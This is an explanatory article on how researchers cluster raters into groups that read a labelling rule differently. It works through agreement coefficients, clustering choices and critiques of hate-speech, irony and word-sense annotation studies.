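# Grouping Raters by How They Read a Rule: What Clusters in Label Data Show

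## What is an interpretive school among raters?

A rater is a person or an AI model that assigns labels, and an item is one thing to label, such as a social media post, a sentence from a medical paper, or a chatbot's response. Many studies call raters "annotators" or "workers". Developers use these labels to train and test AI systems. Raters often apply a written rule. For example, a social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, and an AI developer may want to know which of a model's responses comply with the developer's guidelines. A provision is one rule or clause in such a policy or set of guidelines.

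An interpretive school is a group of raters who consistently apply the same reading of a rule, where another group applies a different one. A reading is an understanding of the rule that determines which items comply with it. The same raters sometimes end up on the same side of disagreements repeatedly, and this may be because the rule's wording allows more than one reading. The term "interpretive school" therefore covers both a pattern in the labels and a reason for it, but only the pattern is observable.

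### One provision, two readings

Suppose a guideline says that an assistant must not give "specific medical advice". Under reading A, the rule bars only advice tailored to one person, so the assistant may give general information about a drug. Under reading B, it bars any dosage figure, no matter who asks, but allows advice without one. Both readings have some basis in the word "specific", since advice can be specific to a patient or specific about an amount.

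Some readings of a rule are not defensible. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for AI with statutes and sets three conditions for a reasonable interpretation. It must rely on the text of the rule, have some legal or practical support, and be reasoned without contradiction. Readings A and B plausibly meet all three. A reading on which the provision forbids all talk of illness would have trouble meeting the first, because it makes the word "specific" redundant. The paper also gives an example similar to the invented case. In the rule "minimize harm", harm can mean only physical harm or also include emotional and reputational harm.

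Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the assistant gives the standard maximum. Of six raters, three label the response compliant and three label it a violation. They may have split between readings A and B. But six coin tosses would also split evenly 31% of the time (20 of 64 outcomes), and it is just as possible that three raters applied reading A carefully while the other three skimmed. A bigger panel doesn't help much. An even split among 600 raters would leave little doubt about the proportion, but each rater would still have given only one label, with no second label from the same person to compare it with.

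More items from the same raters do help. Some of these should be contested items, on which the two readings give different labels, and some should be control items, on which every defensible reading gives the same label. The labels go into a label matrix, which has one row per rater and one column per item. An invented example:

| | 1. Maximum daily paracetamol dose, general question | 2. "Stop your blood-pressure tablets", to one user about her own case | 3. Usual ibuprofen dose, general question | 4. A named cream for one user's own rash, no amount | 5. "Take 20 mg each morning", to a user who gave her age and diagnosis | 6. What a cholesterol test measures |
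|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | complies | violates | complies | violates | violates | complies |
| Rater 2 | complies | violates | complies | violates | violates | complies |
| Rater 3 | complies | violates | complies | violates | violates | complies |
| Rater 4 | violates | complies | violates | complies | violates | complies |
| Rater 5 | violates | complies | violates | complies | violates | complies |
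| Rater 6 | violates | complies | violates | complies | violates | complies |

Items 1 to 4 are contested and items 5 and 6 are controls. An answer key is the full set of labels that a reading implies for the items. Raters 1 to 3 reproduced the key of reading A, and raters 4 to 6 reproduced the key of reading B. Two raters from the same trio agree on all six items, while two from different trios agree only on the two controls. Independent guessing is not a plausible explanation for this pattern. Once item 1 has divided the raters into these trios, six coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of repeating the division on any one other item, and a 1 in 32,768 chance of repeating it on items 2, 3 and 4 together. These odds apply only to independent guessing, so they don't rule out the possibility that the raters in a trio share something other than a reading.

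Real matrices have gaps, because raters usually label only some of the items, and they contain mistakes. Having many responses from each rater still helps a great deal, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much in one setting. Four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained every label in writing. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which rater had written a given response, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. After they removed part of the influence of the sentences themselves, the classifier was right for 57.3% of single responses and for 96.4% of averages over fifty responses by the same rater.

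Much of the information in that result comes from the written explanations, including habits such as length and quotation, so fifty labels without explanations might not identify a rater nearly as well. A stable habit also need not reflect how the rater interprets the rule. Chen and colleagues found that one rater used "neutral" more than the others did and another used "contradiction" more.

Methods that group raters usually start from agreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) states the premise that when two raters independently assign the same label, their agreement suggests a shared perspective and justifies putting them in one cluster. Researchers on text annotation had earlier split their workers in a similar way, which they called crowd parting. Agreement can only suggest a shared perspective, because raters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with it.

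### Six explanations of a recurring split

When the same raters keep dividing in the same way, at least these explanations are open:

- Some raters may be careless at random, labelling without attention to the provision, and over a small number of items their labels can line up by luck.
- Some may share a shortcut, for instance marking every response that contains a number.
- Some may share a mistake, such as working from an outdated copy of the guideline, which they would correct as soon as somebody pointed it out.
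- Some may simply be stricter, and find violations more readily whichever provision they have in front of them.
- Some may label by their values, so that a rater who wants assistants to help people without access to a doctor lets more through, whatever the wording.
- Or both groups may apply the provision with care and read it differently, in which case they are interpretive schools.

(A grouping method can also carve groups out of labels that contain none, but that is a fact about the method and not about the raters.)

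In the invented matrix, strictness is a poor explanation because every rater found exactly three violations. The shortcut is harder to dismiss, since someone who only scanned each response for a numeral would produce exactly the rows of raters 4 to 6. Reading B and the shortcut would give different labels only on an item with a harmless number, such as a helpline's phone number, and this matrix has no such item.

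All of these explanations are plausible, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters, contains evidence for most of them. One study found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some raters choose labels strategically to earn more. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are associated with lenient ratings, and moral values shape judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does. Underspecified tasks allow several valid interpretations and lead raters to disagree systematically.

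The 25% figure also limits how closely raters in the same school can be expected to agree. Suppose two raters read a rule the same way, choose between two labels, and make independent errors often enough that each contradicts themselves on a quarter of repeated items. They would then also disagree with each other on about a quarter of items. A school in real data is therefore a tendency to agree, and a search for groups of raters with identical labels will find hardly any.

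Researchers often sort disagreement into noise and signal, but that sorting is awkward here. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, errors or unclear guidelines, and as signal when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement between two careful groups who read an unclear provision differently would therefore count as noise, along with the errors of raters who weren't paying attention. This makes sense if the aim is a clean dataset, since clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. But someone who wants to know whether the provision is ambiguous would need to count that disagreement as signal.

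*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the dataset's creators want each rater's own view and welcome differences of belief. In prescriptive annotation, they want every rater to apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. Disagreement then means either that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Judging compliance with a provision is prescriptive work, so disagreement calls for training the raters in the first case and rewriting the clause in the second.

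Röttger and colleagues also tested how much guidelines affect agreement. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinion, the second received detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The brief rule therefore left raters about as divided as no rule at all, and the invented medical provision is also a brief rule.

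The 0.78 does not show how the remaining disagreement was distributed. It could come from mistakes spread evenly over twenty raters, or from a handful of raters who all read one clause in an unusual way. Xu and Jurgens object more generally that measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do not separate ambiguity from unreliability. High agreement also does not always mean that a rule has become clear. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality, because they force raters into choices that the raters may not think valid. One of their examples is a sentence about Monica Lewinsky, who "came here to get away from the chaos in" the capital. Under one published set of guidelines, the sentence expresses that she is located in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it.

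### How researchers came to keep individual labels

For a long time, the standard practice was to collect several labels per item, reduce them to one and discard the rest. The simplest way to do this is a majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a more refined method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Using patient records as their example, they described a model that estimates how often each observer errs, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Many later models build on theirs and share its assumption that every item has one true label and that disagreement is error.

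That assumption is misleading when raters read a rule differently. If we add a seventh rater who holds reading A to the invented matrix, the majority vote matches reading A's key on all six items. Raters 4 to 6 then appear to be wrong on four of them, and this high error rate hides their consistency.

Aroyo and Welty argued against the idea of a single truth, drawing on their experience with medical texts. One of their examples is a sentence stating that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A reader who asks why the shortage mattered may conclude that the sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, while a more literal reader will find no such statement. They argued that disagreement can be a sign of a vague sentence or of a bad worker. To separate the two, they compared workers with one another across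 many sentences and looked, among other things, for workers who consistently agreed with each other. Workers who kept disagreeing with the crowd and generally agreed with no other worker counted as low quality. This is a sensible filter, but it would also exclude a worker who was alone in holding a good reading, and it would miss spammers who share a habit.

Later work strengthened the case for keeping every label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority vote on eight tasks. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. The paper allows that some of the 27 may have been careless or confused, but with only majority labels, nobody could see that they disagreed or investigate why. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation"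 for plausible differences and reserved "error" for mistakes such as attention slips. She urged researchers to release un-aggregated labels, even if only for part of a dataset, together with information such as rater identifiers. Without identifiers, a dataset that reports seven votes against three on each item preserves the disagreement, but nobody can use it to rebuild the rows of the matrix.

By 2024 the movement was called perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) distinguished a weak form, which collects and analyses individual labels, from a strong form, which also trains or tests models on them. Xu and Jurgens (January 2026) describe a field that has moved from removing disagreement to predicting it, first for individual raters, then for groups, and lately for whole distributions of labels. They find that most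 of this modelling concerns the raters, and that few models represent the effect of the task, including how its instructions are phrased. A provision is part of the instructions, so interpretive schools would come from this little-studied source of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens add that observed disagreement may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue, and *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) notes that few models separate signal from noise.

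In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that annotation still largely treats disagreement as technical noise. Their review is a critical reading of the literature, not a count of practices. They also describe workers who suppress their own judgment because deviating from instructions can cost them their pay. This pressure may hide interpretive schools, because raters who hold a minority reading may learn to label as the requester seems to want. The split will then be missing from the label matrix even though the provision is still ambiguous.

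Labels alone also don't record why raters chose them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that under the usual approaches, raters don't record which guideline they relied on for an item. The one earlier exception it identifies is a project on antisemitism in which raters had to name the guideline that applied. Even such a record may not give the rater's actual reason, since a rater can choose a label first and then look for a guideline to match it.

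## How are raters grouped from their labels alone?

The usual procedure has five steps. Researchers arrange the labels in a matrix, measure how well each pair of raters agrees on the items both labelled, convert agreement into distance, run an algorithm that groups raters who are close together, and decide how many groups to keep. They don't need the text of the items, the wording of the rule or any information about the raters, so the procedure works even on old datasets that identify raters only by number. But each step involves a choice that can change the groups, as an example small enough to work out by hand shows.

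### From labels to distances

Six invented raters judge eight responses against one provision, marking 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Items 1 to 4 are controls, and 5 to 8 are contested.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
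| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A1 and A2 both read the rule to mean that none of the four contested items violates it, while B1 and B2 both read it to mean that all four do. C and D are careless.

A1 and A2 agree on all eight items, as do B1 and B2. Each of the other thirteen pairs among the six raters agrees on exactly four. A1 therefore has the same raw agreement with B1, who applies the provision carefully but reads it differently, as with C, who isn't applying it at all.

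The control items distinguish these cases. Under both readings, their labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. The A and B raters all score 4 out of 4 on them, while C and D score 2 out of 4, the average score from tossing a coin. An agreement score over all eight items hides this difference because it combines the control items with the contested ones. To use the difference, researchers have to know beforehand which items are controls, and with an old dataset they usually don't.

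Most methods replace raw agreement with a chance-corrected coefficient. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each labelled at random but kept their own rate of violations. A1 finds violations in a quarter of the items and B1 in three quarters, so their chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. They actually agree on half the items, which gives a kappa of 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. C finds violations in half the items, so chance agreement between A1 and C is 0.5 and their kappa is 0.

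Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement).

Chance disagreement here is the probability that two labels differ when we draw them at random from all the labels the pair gave. A1 and B1 together gave sixteen labels, eight of each kind, so two draws differ with probability 8/15, or 0.533. Alpha is then 1 − 0.5 / 0.533, about 0.06.

| Pairs | Items agreed on | Kappa | Alpha | Distance (1 − alpha) |
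|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2, B1 with B2 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either A with either B | 4 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| C with D | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| C or D with any A or B | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the usual conversion to distance. Raters who give identical labels are at distance 0, raters who agree as often as chance predicts are at distance 1, and raters who agree less often than that are at distances above 1.

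Thirteen pairs have the same raw agreement but slightly different scores after correction for chance, and the two coefficients don't change the same pairs. Kappa places the A and B raters closer to each other than to C and D. Alpha does too, but it places the careless raters equally close to each other. These differences come from how often each rater found a violation and how each formula uses those rates to estimate chance agreement, not from how anyone understood the provision.

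### From distances to groups

Two clustering algorithms are common in this work. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each rater to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its raters, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between raters and their centres. Ward's linkage starts with each rater in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to that sum. The mergers form a tree, or dendrogram, which the researcher can cut at the height that gives the number of groups they want.

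We can run Ward's linkage on the example by treating each row as a point in eight dimensions. The squared distance between two raters is then simply the number of items on which they disagree. Merging A1 with A2 and B1 with B2 costs nothing. After that, every remaining distance is the same, so the sizes of the groups decide what happens. Merging groups of m and n raters adds mn / (m + n) times the squared distance between their centres:

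- C with D: 1/2 × 4 = 2
- C or D with the A pair or the B pair: 2/3 × 4 = 2.67
- the A pair with the B pair: 1 × 4 = 4

So C and D merge, and a cut at three groups gives the A raters, the B raters and a third group of two careless people who agree on half the items. All these two share is that each was in a group of one, and Ward's formula gives a smaller distance when the groups are small.

A cut at two groups is worse. The cheapest next merger adds C and D to one of the careful pairs, at a cost of 3, and it costs the same whichever pair they join. The result is one interpretive school by itself and another with two careless raters in it, and an arbitrary tie-break determines which school gets them. The best k-means solutions for two and three groups are the same, because k-means minimises the same sum. (k-means has to average points, so researchers who start from a table of distances can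 use each rater's row of distances as coordinates. With the alpha distances above, this also gives the same groups.)

The matrix contains two interpretive schools, but asking for two groups does not recover them. The most accurate description has four groups, two of which contain one person each. Some indices can help find that number. The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between group centres with the spread inside groups, and higher is better. In the example it rises from 2.9 for two groups to 5.0 for three, and it becomes infinite for four because the raters within each group gave identical labels, which hardly ever happens in real data. The index isn't defined for a single group, so it can be used to compare two groups with five but not to show that the raters form no groups at all.

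### From searching every split to clustering

In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) grouped raters by their agreement on hate speech labels, without a clustering algorithm. They tried every possible split into two groups and kept the one with the highest average "polarization index". For a single item, this index multiplies the average agreement within the groups by one minus the agreement among all raters. The index reaches 1 when each group is unanimous and the groups contradict each other.

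This search is thorough, but it quickly becomes impossible as the number of raters grows. Six raters can be split into two groups in 31 ways, fourteen in 8,191, and 111 in about 10^33. The search also needs a label from every rater on every item. Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021), in *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, therefore computed alpha for every pair of raters and used k-means to cluster the raters by this pairwise agreement. They then grouped the raters again by the words that seemed to matter to them, measuring for each rater how strongly the presence of a word went with the label "hate speech". They kept only the raters whom both groupings put on the same side. Akhtar's doctoral thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, sets out the method in detail.

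The second grouping does use the text of the items, and it excludes raters who are hard to group. It left out one of six raters in a dataset of tweets about Brexit, one of five in an Italian dataset on homophobia, and 25 of 111 in a large English dataset. The remaining groups are tidier partly because of these exclusions. The word statistic also needs a label from every rater for every item, so the researchers filled each gap with "not hate speech". In the English dataset, where three people labelled each tweet, about 97% of the average rater's labels were filled in this way.

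Akhtar reports these results for the six datasets:

| Dataset | Raters | Sizes of the two groups | Hate labels in each group | Alpha in each group | Alpha, all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 6 | 3 and 2 | 20.5% and 5.8% | 0.58 and 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Racism | 4 | 3 and 1 | 4.2% and 1.7% | 0.25 and none | 0.23 |
| Sexism | 4 | 3 and 1 | 16.4% and 11.1% | 0.63 and none | 0.58 |
| Homophobia (Italian) | 5 | 2 and 2 | 9.3% and 22.1% | 0.38 and 0.39 | 0.35 |
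| Hate speech (Italian) | 14 | 7 and 7 | 30.9% and 22.3% | 0.03 and 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Hate speech (English) | 111 | 45 and 41 | 4.1% and 15.4% | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0.58 |

The Brexit data offer the best check because the researchers knew who the raters were. Three were migrants with a Muslim background and three were not migrants. Grouping them by label agreement alone, before the word filter removed anyone, reproduced that division exactly. If all 31 possible splits were equally likely, chance would produce this match about 3% of the time, so the result is respectable, though it comes from only six people. The disagreement between the groups was also one-sided. On 62 tweets, all three migrants chose "hate speech" and all three non-migrants chose "not hate speech", and the reverse never happened. A lower threshold for hate speech among the migrants could produce this pattern even if all six raters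 took the term to mean the same thing.

The racism and sexism datasets are a weaker check. In both, the method separated one row of labels from experts (feminists and anti-racism activists) from three rows of labels from crowd workers. But the expert row was a majority vote among the experts, so it was a different kind of row from the start.

I find it hard to see any shared perspective in the first Italian hate-speech group.

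One cluster contains seven raters who agreed with each other. The other seven have an alpha of 0.03, which is close to chance and well below the 0.23 for all fourteen raters. They seem to be the raters left over after the algorithm grouped those who agreed, rather than a second camp. The researchers had set k, the number of clusters, to 2 for every dataset after inspecting two-dimensional plots and because they were looking for two opposed camps, so the remaining raters had to form a group.

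### When most of the matrix is empty

In *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, Lo and Basile (2023) kept the agreement measure but dropped the word filter. Their data came from 74 raters in Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, who judged whether replies on Reddit and Twitter were ironic. Each rater labelled only about 200 of the 3,000 post-and-reply texts, so at least 2,800 cells in each rater's row were empty. With about five labels per text, two raters had on average only about ten texts in common. For a pair with ten shared texts, changing one label moves raw agreement by ten percentage points.

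Of the 2,701 possible pairs of raters, 82 had no text that both raters had labeled. Clustering requires a distance for every pair, so Lo and Basile set alpha to 0 for these, as if the two raters had agreed exactly as often as chance predicts. They report that such pairs make up about 1% of the total, but 82 of 2,701 is 3%.

In another 158 pairs, alpha was undefined even though the raters agreed on every text they shared. This happens when all the labels in the pair's pool are the same, because chance disagreement is then zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Lo and Basile set alpha to 1 for these pairs, which puts the two raters at distance 0. Two people who share three texts and call all of them "not ironic" therefore count as closer than two people who agree on 19 of 20 texts with varied labels. Together, the two repairs account for almost 9% of the distances.

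The second repair probably also favours people who rarely see irony. Suppose two raters share five texts and label them independently. The chance that both answer "not ironic" to all five is about 15% if each finds irony in 17% of texts, but about 0.3% if each finds it in 44%.

Ward's linkage on these distances gave five groups, of 18, 12, 19, 15 and 10 raters. They applied the label "ironic" in 17.1%, 43.6%, 31.9%, 44.7% and 19.8% of cases respectively. Differences this large suggest that strictness may partly explain the grouping. It can't fully explain it, because the method separated two groups with rates near 44%.

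Lo and Basile also tried a representation that doesn't use pairwise agreement. They gave every text two columns and coded "ironic" as 01, "not ironic" as 10 and a gap as 00. They first tried ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few new columns that preserve most of the variation between rows, but it produced an uninformative tree. They then used kernel PCA, which compares rows with a different measure of similarity, to compress the matrix to 60 dimensions. They tried several kernels and chose cosine similarity because it gave the most balanced groups. Ward's linkage then produced four groups, of 5, 28, 15 and 26 raters, with irony rates from 24.1% to 40.3%.

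The same labels produced two rather different sets of groups. Lo and Basile compared each set with the raters' gender, nationality and generation, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for a match no better than chance. The agreement-based groups scored between −0.01 and 0.03 on all three traits. The kernel PCA groups scored 0.10 on nationality and close to 0 on the other two. On adjusted mutual information, a related measure, they scored 0.20 for nationality. All five members of the smallest kernel PCA group were Indian, and ten of the fourteen American raters were in the largest.

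Lo and Basile conclude that kernel PCA better captures how nationality shapes the perception of irony. That may be right, but raters could also look similar because they received the same texts. With this coding of gaps, the cosine similarity of two raters is the number of texts they labelled the same way, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of texts they each labelled. A text adds nothing to the first number if they disagree on it or if only one of them saw it. If raters from one country shared more texts with each other than with the rest, the groups would follow nationality to some extent even if nationality had no effect on the perception of irony.

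The near-zero scores for the agreement-based groups are just as hard to interpret. Lo and Basile suggest that the groups may reflect influences beyond common demographic traits, but groups that reflected mostly noise in ten-text comparisons would also score near zero.

### Who decides how many groups there are?

Lo and Basile considered dividing the raters into two to five groups. They also considered eleven, because an earlier study had sorted the same raters into eleven demographic categories. They compared the options using the Calinski–Harabasz index and the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how much each group resembles its nearest neighbour (lower is better). Fewer groups were better separated by the first index but more alike by the second. Lo and Basile minimised the ratio between the two indices, which gave five groups for agreement and four for kernel PCA.

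Lo and Basile also report that two other algorithms "did not converge to usable clusters" on their data: DBSCAN, which groups only raters in dense regions and can leave the rest unassigned, and affinity propagation, which determines the number of groups itself. These failures are informative because Ward's linkage returns five groups from any 74 raters if the user requests five. The four kernel PCA groups also formed at nearly the same height in the tree, between 2.07 and 2.23, which Lo and Basile note means there is little distance between them. Whether a number of groups is right for a dataset depends partly on stability, which these indices don't test.

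*Beyond Majority Voting*, published in May 2026, covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and uses a simpler method to group raters. For each pair of raters, the algorithm computes Cohen's kappa on the items both have labelled. Where an item can have several labels at once, it instead uses Jaccard similarity, the number of labels the two raters share divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. It subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance, then groups the raters by running k-means on the distances. A majority vote within each group determines that group's label for each item.

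The number of groups is the smallest number of raters that any text has, so if some texts have three labels and none has fewer, there are three groups. The stated reason is that at least one group will then represent each text, but any number of groups would do that, because every label belongs to a rater and every rater belongs to a group. The other reasons given are computing resources and a preference for odd numbers, which prevent ties in a later vote. These are sensible engineering reasons, but none concerns how many perspectives the raters hold, so the method imposes the number of groups rather than inferring it from the labels. An English emotion dataset with 82 raters and a Yoruba sentiment dataset with four raters both got three groups.

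The groups can have very different amounts of training data. Eleven people labelled the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one contributing 7,982 labels and another 676. The algorithm divided them into two groups of three, with 9,736 and 1,266 training texts, and a group of five, with 8,208.

When the number of raters per item equals the total number of raters, the rule puts each rater in a group of one, so no clustering takes place. This happened in 25 of the 40 datasets. Only the other 15 provide evidence about clustering, but the averages for each task combine both kinds of dataset.

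*Beyond Majority Voting* presents its use of anonymous identifiers as an advance, and claims that earlier clustering, including that of Fell and colleagues and of Lo and Basile, relied on metadata such as culture and demographics. It is wrong about Lo and Basile, who formed their groups from labels alone and compared them with demographics afterwards. Fell and colleagues likewise used the backgrounds they knew to check their groups. The newer algorithm follows much the same steps as theirs, with kappa in place of alpha. *Voices in a Crowd* takes a more distinct approach, training a model on raters' behaviour and clustering the representations it learns.

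### Better classifiers as evidence for the groups

Lo and Basile, like *Beyond Majority Voting*, support their groups by showing that they improve a classifier. Both train a model on each group's labels, combine the models' predictions by vote, and compare the result with that of a single model trained on the majority label. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives each label equal weight.

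Lo and Basile's single model scored 0.585 on held-out irony data, compared with 0.619 for the vote among the five agreement-based groups and 0.589 for the vote among the four kernel PCA groups. On a separate collection of tweets, the scores were 0.448, 0.462 and 0.470, in the same order. Grouping scored higher in every comparison, but the gains were small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the single model. Grouping also lowered accuracy slightly in every case, because the single model more often gave the common answer, "not ironic".

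The gains in *Beyond Majority Voting* are larger. In the fifteen datasets with real clustering, its best group-based model beat both the majority-label model and the best model of individual raters thirteen times. The exceptions were Oromo emotion data and Igbo hate-speech data, where individual modelling won by 0.6 points on a scale of 100. Some improvements were much larger than that. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, for example, the score rose from 23.5 with the majority-label model to 71.8 with the best group-based model. Group models won less often when both approaches used voting. A vote among group models beat a vote among individual models in eleven datasets and lost in four.

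These gains don't show that the models preserved minority views, because both studies used the majority label as the correct answer on the test. A model that had learned a minority group's view perfectly would have lost points wherever that view differed from the majority's. *Beyond Majority Voting* offers another explanation for part of its advantage over individual modelling. Some raters had labelled too few texts to train a good model, and pooling several raters gives each model more to learn from.

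Pooling raters at random would do that too. If researchers randomly assigned raters to three groups the same sizes as the clusters, each model would still have more data than one rater could supply, and a vote among several models may well beat a single model however the raters are grouped. A more useful test would compare agreement-based groups with random groups of equal size, but neither study reports one.

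## What did studies of text annotation find when they split the workers into groups?

Three older studies, from 2010, 2016 and 2019, checked groups of raters more directly than by training a better classifier. They looked at what the raters had labelled and how some of them differed from the rest. In the first study, raters chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. In the other two, they marked the words that name particular people, places, organisations and so on, a task called entity annotation. Both entity studies describe raters who depart from expert labels in consistent ways. Although the tasks were much the same, one study treats these departures as valid interpretations and the other treats them as mistakes.

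### Ten words and their senses

In *Anveshan*, Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) asked five or six trained raters to choose the sense of ten common English words in 100 occurrences each. The raters chose from the senses in WordNet, a database that gives definitions and examples for each one. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.68 for "time" to 0.37 for "know" and "say". The raters' training and software were the same for every word, so the researchers suspected that some words had senses that were more subjective or harder to tell apart.

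They expected low agreement to have one of three causes. A few raters might be outliers who label very differently from everyone else. Raters might choose between two senses more or less at random because the definitions are too similar. Or the same half of the raters might always pick one sense while the other half always picks another, perhaps because of a trait such as age.

To find these patterns, the researchers calculated what share of each rater's labels went to each sense. If P and Q are the shares for two raters and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

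JSD(P, Q) = ½ KLD(P, M) + ½ KLD(Q, M),

where KLD(P, M) is the sum of P(i) × log(P(i) / M(i)) over all senses i. The divergence is 0 when both raters used every sense equally often. It takes no account of which sentence got which sense. Suppose two raters each choose sense 1 for 50 sentences and sense 2 for the other 50, but disagree on every sentence. Their divergence is 0, although their alpha is close to −1. A low divergence is therefore only a hint that two raters think alike, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also reported alpha for some of the pairs.

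The clearest outlier was rater A108, who chose "none of the above" for "long" far more often than the others did. Removing her labels raised alpha from 0.67 to 0.80, and removing one or two raters also raised it for five other words. But alpha nearly always rises when we remove the person who disagrees most with the rest, so the increase doesn't show that A108 was wrong. Raters were supposed to choose "none of the above" when, among other cases, the word belonged to a fixed phrase with its own meaning. A careful rater could treat "in the long run" as such a phrase or choose the sense of "long" that concerns time. A108 may have seen fixed phrases where the other five raters didn't. For "fair", the researchers removed two of the five raters, a large share to treat as outliers.

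Their example of systematic disagreement was the word "show". Alpha for all five raters was 0.46. A102 and A105 used the senses in similar proportions and had an alpha of 0.52 with each other, A107 and A108 had 0.53, and A101 differed from everyone. I don't think these numbers establish two groups. With 100 sentences, a pairwise alpha near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, about as large as the difference between either pair's alpha and the whole panel's. Five raters also form ten pairs, so two pairs would look closer than average anyway, and A101's low agreement with the others lowers the overall alpha.

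For "say", A101 preferred the sense "expressing words" and A103 preferred "report or maintain". Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the two senses might be confusable, but these preferences are closer to what they had called a systematic difference than to random choice. The two explanations are hard to separate, because when definitions overlap, each rater has to decide where to draw the line, and two raters who draw it in different places will disagree systematically.

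Raters disagreed about the noun "work" (alpha was 0.62), but the researchers found neither an outlier nor a subset of raters who agreed especially well with each other.

They also paid untrained workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label three of the ten words. Alpha among these fourteen or fifteen workers was 0.25 for "fair", 0.15 for "long" and 0.08 for "quiet". The researchers then checked every subset of the workers. For "long" and "quiet", no subset agreed as well as the same number of trained raters. For "fair", five workers had an alpha of 0.61, higher than the 0.54 of the five trained raters. When the researchers combined these two groups, alpha fell to 0.43.

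That result looks more like two interpretive schools than anything among the trained raters alone, since each group agreed better internally than the two did together. Training may have taught one group a distinction that the other drew differently. But there are 2,002 ways to choose five people from fourteen, and the highest agreement among so many possible groups will be partly due to luck. The result would be more convincing if the same five people had also agreed on sentences that weren't used to select them.

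### Why did no group match the experts?

Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, introduced the term "crowd-parting" for separating workers by shared patterns in their responses. They clustered crowd workers who had annotated entities in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and presented the groups as a view between individual workers and aggregated results. Grouping makes it easy to see whether the people who marked "French" as an entity in one tweet also marked "German" in another. Totals don't show this, and comparing every worker's labels by hand is slow.

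Kairam and Heer describe the interpretations they found as "divergent, but valid". Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues later summarised the finding in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018): disagreement can depend on how conservatively or liberally workers interpret the category definitions. For example, in the sentence "The French finance minister met Siemens executives in Bonn", a conservative worker might mark only "Siemens" and "Bonn", while a liberal one might add "French" and perhaps "finance minister", since that phrase refers to a particular person.

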